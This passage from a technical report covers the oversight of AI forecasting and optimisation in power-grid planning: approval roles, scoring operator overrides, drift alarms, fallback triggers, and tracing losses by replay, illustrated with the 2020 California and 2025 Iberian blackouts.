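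The test also leaves out the step that matters most for planning, which is passing a forecast to an optimiser. The nine tools can retrieve data, start forecasts and simulate power flow, but none of them is an optimiser, so the results don't show whether a language model would pass on the right forecast. No human operators took part, and the test program approved the requests automatically. The four models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Stronger models would probably choose tools better, but they might still pick the wrong day.

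If the design is extended to planning, the language model should pass the optimiser a reference to a stored forecast, not type out the forecast itself. The separate checks on the forecasting program and the optimiser then still apply in full. The auditor also needs to test how the language model turns the operator's questions into tool requests, using questions with known answers and data sources that are easily confused. The auditor should check the commentary around the numbers too, because the language model still writes it and could call a margin comfortable when it isn't. The operator should store every tool request and result so that an auditor can rerun the forecast and the plan without the language model, which might phrase its requests differently the second time.

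## Overseeing the system in use and tracing bad outcomes

Tests before approval show how a forecaster or optimiser behaved on past data and invented cases. Once the system is in use, staff have to approve its output every day and notice when it gets worse. After a bad outcome, someone has to work out which part of the system caused it.

### Who approves what

In 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for power grids, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. It is a sensible starting point for a control room, but it leaves out planning, so it doesn't cover who should approve the next day's demand forecast or a new line limit.

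Later guidance says more about people's role. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the voluntary advice from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, urges caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the regional reliability body Texas RE, describes AI as a moderate risk and recommends human review of its recommendations. Neither document gives separate rules for reviewing forecasts, constraints and plans, but a reasonable division follows from what each reviewer can check in time:

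| What needs approval | Who is best placed | What they can judge in time | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's forecast | Forecasting staff on shift | Whether it is up to date and in line with other forecasts | Whether its stated probabilities are right |
| A new constraint or penalty | A network engineer, with a second engineer checking | Whether it matches the equipment and the operating rule | Every plan it will affect |
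| Today's plan | The control-room operator | Broken limits, surprising starts, plants known to be under repair | Whether a much cheaper plan exists |

The time available can be very short. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, give a simple formula for it:

**last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect.**

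Suppose plant B has to be running by 18:00 and takes 20 hours to start, so the operator has to decide by 22:00 the evening before. If the plan arrives at 21:30 with 15 recommended starts, the operator has two minutes for each. That is enough time to remember that a plant is under repair, but not to confirm that a start belongs in the cheapest plan. An auditor should compare the arrival time of each plan with the deadline for the decision. If the difference is often a few minutes, the approval is mostly a formality, and the operator needs to rely on automatic checks.

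The person's task also differs between sectors. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers who look for solutions by hand and check them in simulations, and air traffic supervisors who decide by themselves when to split or merge sectors. Railways are considering designs in which software reschedules trains automatically and a supervisor adjusts settings, such as how long a delay must be before the software acts. Nobody approves individual plans in that design, so the history of the settings is the approval record.

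### Scoring overrides

An override is a person's change to a forecast or plan, and the interface record keeps the change beside the original. CISA adds that logs should identify the AI separately from any human user. Otherwise an auditor may not be able to tell whether a person or the AI made a change under a shared control-room login.

To score an override, the operator compares what the chosen plan cost with what the rejected plan would have cost. In the three-plant example, overriding the optimiser to start B saves €506,000 if demand reaches 1,050 MW and wastes €2,200 if it stays at 920 MW. The result from one evening shows very little about whether the override was a good decision, since a person who starts B because of a storm warning may have been right even if the storm misses the city.

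Scores are more informative over a year. Suppose the optimiser leaves B off on 300 evenings and staff start it anyway on 20 of them. Demand is high on one of the 20, so the overrides save €506,000 and waste €41,800. An auditor who looked only at the overrides would credit staff with good judgement, so the auditor also needs to check the 280 evenings when staff accepted the plan. If demand was high on three of those, it was high on four evenings in 300, or 1.3%, well above the 0.43% at which B is worth starting. Unless somebody can tell the dangerous evenings apart, B should have run on all 300. In that case staff are making up for a forecaster that doesn't report the risk of high demand, and training them would not solve the problem.

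Staff who edit forecasts need a different score. The operator can compare the errors of the original and edited forecasts over the same hours, grouped by the reason staff gave for each edit. For example, edits for "unusual weather" might halve the error while edits for "operator experience" increase it.

### Do operators rely on advice too much?

CISA warns that people who depend on AI can miss a danger that the AI misses, and can lose the skills to run equipment without it. But ERCOT expects machine-learning tools to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions in critical moments, and CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, discusses using AI to handle data overload and the growing mental load on operators. CISA notes that false alarms from AI can add to that load.

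Recent work with operators has produced designs that could be tested. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed a control room at the grid operator TenneT and designed a tool in which people and software plan together. In one scenario, four forecasts agree that lines will be overloaded but disagree about where. The operator asks for an optimised plan for each of two forecasts, tries each plan on the other forecast, and chooses one that works for both. The operator waits before carrying out the plan and monitors whether it would still be effective. In another scenario, the software does this monitoring and warns the operator if the plan becomes less effective.

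Such a tool would let the operator do more than accept or reject a finished plan, and would leave a record of the alternatives. But the design study reports no measured results, so it can't show that operators would notice more errors. The article by Mussi and colleagues is based on a workshop with grid, rail and air traffic organisations and mainly sets out use cases and research directions. They write that real examples of people and AI learning from each other remain limited.

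An operator that wants to know whether explanations help its own staff should therefore run an experiment. It could show staff 200 past planning cases in a simulator, half with a sound plan and half with a planted fault, and give explanations to a random half of the staff. These results are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted | 90 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
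| Faulty plans accepted | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 152 of 200 |

The explanations make people more willing to accept every plan, including the faulty ones. Evaluators who recorded only acceptance, or asked staff whether they liked the explanations, could have counted this as a success. Measuring the loss as eight decisions in 200 also understates it, because rejecting a sound plan may waste a few minutes, while accepting a faulty one may cause a power cut.

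Half of the plans in such a test are faulty, so staff will be more alert than in a normal week, when nearly every plan is sound. The operator could follow the test with longer sessions that contain only one or two faults. If eight people make all the decisions, the results are also much weaker evidence about future staff than 200 independent decisions would be.

### Alarms for the forecaster

A forecaster can drift, meaning that it gets worse without any fault in its code, for instance because a new data centre has changed demand. CISA recommends watching for drift and mentions statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that distinguishes ordinary variation from a real change. CISA lets the operator set the alarm levels.

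Suppose evening demand normally differs from the forecast by about 20 MW (the standard deviation), with no bias. A data centre then adds 30 MW every evening. An alarm that sounds when demand is 60 MW above the forecast would need chance to supply the other 30 MW, which happens on about one evening in 15. A cumulative alarm is faster. It keeps a running total, in megawatts:

**new total = old total + (demand − forecast) − 10, or zero if the result is negative.**

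In normal conditions the total keeps falling back to zero. Once the data centre opens, the total grows by about 20 MW per evening. An alarm set at 100 MW will then sound after about six evenings on average, compared with 15 for the simpler alarm. Both would give a false warning at most about once every two years if the errors were independent and normally distributed. Real errors tend to persist from one day to the next, so the operator should run the alarm on past data before choosing the alarm level.

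This alarm detects only forecasts that are too low. The operator needs a second total for forecasts that are too high, and separate totals for peak hours and for each area with its own constraint. When an alarm sounds, staff should check whether the baseline forecast has also got worse. If it has, demand may be harder to predict that week.

Some problems should trigger an alarm at once, such as a late forecast, a missing input, or a temperature higher than any in the training data. Staff can know that such a forecast is less trustworthy before they see the outcome.

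### Alarms for the optimiser

Most alarms for the optimiser need no statistics. If the separate checking program finds that a plan breaks a limit, staff should see a warning before the plan goes out. They should also see one when the solver finds no plan, or stops at its time limit with an optimality gap above an agreed level.

A single time-out may mean only that the evening was unusually complicated. If time-outs rise from one run in 100 to one in ten, the problem has probably become too large for the time or computer available, and engineers should deal with it before the gaps become expensive.

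Too many false alarms make any alarm useless. CISA asks operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real problem occurs, and an example in Dziho's presentation shows why. A demonstration model labels points on a small test network as normal or at risk of abnormal voltage. Among 45 test points, it flagged 16 of the 21 at risk and two of the 24 normal ones, so 16 of its 18 warnings were right.

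But nearly half of those points were at risk. On a network where only 1% are, the same model would flag about eight risky points and 82 normal ones in every 1,000. Fewer than one warning in ten would be correct, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them. An auditor should check what share of last month's warnings were correct.

### Approving changes

Retraining a forecaster and changing a constraint need different kinds of approval. The evidence for a retrained forecaster is statistical. Engineers should run it alongside the old version, and someone outside their team should compare the two versions' forecasts for the same days.

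If the forecasting model is retrained every month, the operator can approve the procedure instead of each new version. For example, a new version might go live automatically if its errors over the last 60 days were no larger than the old version's, both overall and in peak hours, and if its forecasts for a fixed set of extreme days had changed by less than 3%. Otherwise, a person would decide. The old version should stay available, because some faults appear only in a season that the 60 days didn't cover.

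An engineer can check a constraint change the same day by tracing the new limit to the equipment and rerunning last month's plans with it. If a line's limit falls slightly, the plans should change mainly in hours when the line was close to full. If the new plans start up a distant plant in the middle of the night, someone may have entered the limit in the wrong unit.

Constraint changes can also be urgent. If a storm damages a line at 03:00, staff have to lower its limit immediately and get the second engineer's approval afterwards. Retraining is rarely that urgent, because staff can use another forecast in the meantime. If staff raise a limit in an emergency, it should return to its old value after a few hours unless an engineer confirms the change. A lowered limit should stay in place until an engineer removes it, because automatic expiry would put the full load back on a damaged line.

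It is better to introduce a new forecaster and new constraints on different days. If both change at once and costs rise, the daily figures won't show which change was responsible. Supplier updates count as changes too. CISA suggests contracts that let the operator switch off AI features, and wants suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

### Fallbacks with a stated trigger

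A fallback is the simpler procedure that staff use when a component fails or leaves the conditions it was tested for. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to plan how they would bypass or replace the AI. The thresholds have to come from the operator's own costs. For the three-plant grid they might look like this:

| Trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|
| The demand forecast is missing or more than two hours old | Last week's demand at the same hour, plus a margin |
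| The drift alarm sounds for peak hours | The previous forecaster for those hours, plus a margin |
| The solver stops with a gap above 1% | More solving time if the last time to decide allows it, otherwise the cheapest plan that has passed every check |
| The plan breaks a limit that nobody may break | Withhold the plan and have an engineer adapt the last valid one |

A written trigger for the fallback lets an auditor search the records for every hour in which the condition was met and check that the fallback started. "Use judgement if the forecast looks wrong" is a poor trigger because an auditor can't establish afterwards whether staff followed it.

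The triggers for the forecaster should be sensitive in this example, because a false alarm costs €2,200 if the fallback's margin causes the optimiser to start B unnecessarily, while missing a high evening costs €506,000. But a forecaster that spends half the year in fallback isn't really in use, and the operator should withdraw it.

A fallback also has to work when the main system doesn't. If the main and fallback forecasts depend on the same meter feed, one failure stops both. Staff need practice as well, because a failure would require the manual skills that CISA worries they could lose. An operator could run the fallback for a few quiet hours every month, which would also show how much the fallback costs.

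### Tracing a loss by replay

After an expensive evening, an auditor can use the records to divide the regret between the optimiser and the forecast:

**regret = (cost of the recorded plan − cost of the fully optimised plan for the same forecast) + (cost of that optimised plan − cost of the best plan in hindsight).**

The first bracket is the optimiser's share and the second is the forecast's share. All the costs are for the demand that actually occurred, with running plants free to adjust their output. The auditor finds them in four steps:

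1. Rerun the decision from its records without changing anything. If the result differs from the recorded plan, find out why before going on.
2. Rerun the optimiser on the same forecast, with as much time as it needs.
3. Rerun it with actual demand in place of the forecast.
4. Calculate what each of the three plans would have cost at actual demand.

Two different sequences of events could have left plant B off on the evening when demand reached 1,050 MW. In the first, the forecast was 920 MW and the solver finished. In the second, the forecast was 980 MW, for which the best plan starts B and costs €45,800, but the solver stopped early with a plan that left B off and cost €52,000, an optimality gap of 11.9%.

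| | Forecast of 920 MW, solver finished | Forecast of 980 MW, solver stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded plan at actual demand | B off, €556,000 | B off, €556,000 |
| Fully optimised plan for the forecast | B off, €556,000 | B on, €50,000 |
| Best plan in hindsight | B on, €50,000 | B on, €50,000 |
| Optimiser's share | €0 | €506,000 |
| Forecast's share | €506,000 | €0 |

Customers experienced the same outcome that evening in both cases, but the operator has different things to fix. Although the 980 MW forecast was still 70 MW too low, that error did not contribute to the loss, because the solver would have started B anyway if it had finished.

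A share can be negative. Suppose the forecast was 920 MW and a solver fault started B. At actual demand, the recorded plan costs €50,000 and the fully optimised plan costs €556,000, so the optimiser's share is −€506,000 and the forecast's is +€506,000. The total regret is zero, so nobody would have investigated. This is a good reason to replay some ordinary evenings as well as the bad ones.

### What the split can't settle

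A component can account for a share of the loss without being at fault. If the forecaster correctly put the chance of high demand at 0.2%, leaving B off was the right decision and the €506,000 was bad luck. If it put the chance at 2% and the operator passed only the central figure of 920 MW to the optimiser, the fault was in the interface. The auditor can tell these cases apart only by looking at the stated probabilities over many evenings.

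The result also depends on which correction is made first. With the forecast of 980 MW, the split corrects the solver first and assigns it the whole loss. But the same hurried solver might have started B in time if it had been given 1,050 MW, in which case either correction alone would have prevented the loss. Correcting the forecast first would then assign the whole loss to the forecast, and averaging the two orders, as SHAP does, would assign €253,000 to each. The auditor should therefore also run the hurried solver with 1,050 MW and report the result. If either correction would have been enough, the operator needs to repair both the forecast and the solver.

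Ties between plans can also change the split. At a forecast of about 935.7 MW, plans with B on and B off cost about the same, so a replay could return either. The choice would move €506,000 from one share to the other. The auditor should check for other plans with nearly the same cost before reporting a split.

If a constraint was wrong, a replay that keeps it can miss the whole loss. Suppose plant C was recorded as available but had been out of order since the morning before. The forecast is 920 MW and demand is exactly 920 MW. The optimiser leaves B off and relies on C for 20 MW, which customers then go without, so the evening costs €236,000. Every replay with the recorded constraints returns the same plan, so both shares are zero. With C's true limit of zero, the optimiser would have started B and the evening would have cost €42,200. The difference of €193,800 is a third share, which the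 auditor finds by correcting the constraint before the forecast. If C had broken down after the plan was made, the constraint would have been right at the time, and the auditor would attribute the loss to the prediction that C would keep working.

The auditor should also assign separate shares to people's interventions. If the optimiser started B and an operator removed it, the auditor should attribute the €506,000 to the override. If someone edited the forecast, the auditor should first replay the decision with the original value.

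Actions taken during the evening are harder to account for because they change the outcome. Suppose the operator appeals to the public to save electricity and demand reaches only 1,000 MW instead of 1,050. Plants A and C can barely cover it, for €56,000, while starting B would have reduced the cost to €47,000. The regret is only €9,000, which makes the plan look almost adequate, but the appeal prevented most of the harm. To judge the plan, the auditor needs an estimate of demand without the appeal.

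### California, August 2020

On 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States, CAISO ordered rotating power cuts in California. Greentech Media's *Final Analysis of California’s August Blackouts Yields Few Surprises* reports that hundreds of thousands of customers lost power for about an hour at a time. According to CAISO (2021), the final report by CAISO and two state agencies confirmed three main factors from their preliminary report: extreme weather, resource planning and market practices. The outages are a useful case for tracing a loss because the market practices involved both demand figures and a program that commits power stations, although the official findings don't attribute the outages to AI.

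Electricity suppliers submit bids a day ahead for the demand they expect to serve. CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) gives these shortfalls between the bids and actual demand:

| | 14 August | 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| At peak demand | 3,386 MW | 3,434 MW |
| At the net peak | 1,792 MW | 3,219 MW |

The net peak comes later in the day, when solar output is low and demand is still high. The cuts came in the evening, so the second row is more relevant. The figures are preliminary, but the final report also found that suppliers had underestimated demand.

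These shortfalls may not all be forecast errors, because a bid is a commercial decision as well as a prediction. A supplier can choose how much to buy in advance. CAISO planned rule changes to encourage accurate scheduling, which suggests that incentives were part of the problem. Infrequent usage data was another part. In testimony, the consumer group UCAN quoted the final report as recommending that some suppliers receive their customers' usage data more often so that they could schedule demand more accurately. An auditor would need each supplier's own forecast as well as its bid to separate forecast errors from commercial decisions.

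CAISO's residual unit commitment process could also catch low bids. It compares the day-ahead schedules with CAISO's own load forecast and can commit more supply. CAISO (2020) shows that the process used the upper part of the forecast's confidence range and found too little supply in peak hours.

The market software solved each problem twice, once to set schedules and once to set prices, and the commitment process took its schedules from the pricing run. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020) explains that using the scheduling run would reflect cuts to exports more accurately. CAISO's market monitors concluded in the *Report on System Market Issues August and September* (2020) that an earlier market change had caused the commitment process to mask under-scheduled demand. CAISO (2020) explains that exports scheduled a day ahead also had priority over avoiding power cuts in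 California. CAISO changed the commitment process on 5 September.

In this report's terms, the low bids belong partly to the forecast, and the choice of run and the priority for exports belong to the optimiser's rules. A replay that kept those rules would have shown the program working as designed. To measure how much each part contributed, an auditor would replace the bids with actual demand, switch to the scheduling run, and then change the priority for exports, calculating the power cuts after each step. The official findings identify these faults but do not divide the loss between them in this way.

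Resource planning limits what such a replay could show. Months before the heatwave, suppliers had arranged capacity for a demand level with an even chance of being exceeded in a given year, plus 15%. The market monitors found that this was insufficient for the conditions in August and that the counting rules overestimated what many power sources could deliver in the early evening.

The regret of a day-ahead plan covers only the loss that a better plan could have avoided that day, so an auditor should also report the total harm. In the three-plant grid, if demand reaches 1,350 MW, even the best plan leaves 50 MW unserved because the grid lacks the capacity, yet that plan has zero regret.

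### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is a contrasting case because it was mainly a voltage problem. In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the expert panel's final report (ENTSO-E, 2026). The panel described a combination of causes: oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generators disconnecting. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), lists neither a forecast error nor an AI failure among the causes.

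Grid operators control voltage partly with reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. At 12:32:57, generators near Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. As generators disconnected, the grid lost equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first loss, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid. Automatic systems disconnected customers, but this couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

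Several weaknesses had left the grid exposed. Many wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to the voltage. Some conventional plants did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. Spain also has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

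A perfect demand forecast would not have made those reactors switch faster. If the planning program had no voltage limits, a replay with actual demand could return much the same plan, and both shares of the regret could be close to zero despite a blackout across two countries. The auditor would have to add the missing voltage constraint, for instance by requiring enough plants in the south-west that can control voltage, and check whether the program then selected different plants.

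Checking that new plan would require simulating the grid in time steps of a fraction of a second, since an hourly cost calculation can't show a cascade. The simulation would also need the equipment's real settings. The panel found many protection settings that differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs, so a simulation based on the official rules could wrongly show generators staying connected.

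Nobody could have approved or overridden a plan in those 22 seconds. The human decisions worth auditing came earlier. Staff had taken agreed measures against the oscillations. These worked but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Staff had also disconnected reactors when the voltage was low. To judge those decisions, an auditor would need the time of each switching action and the voltage readings staff could see at the time.
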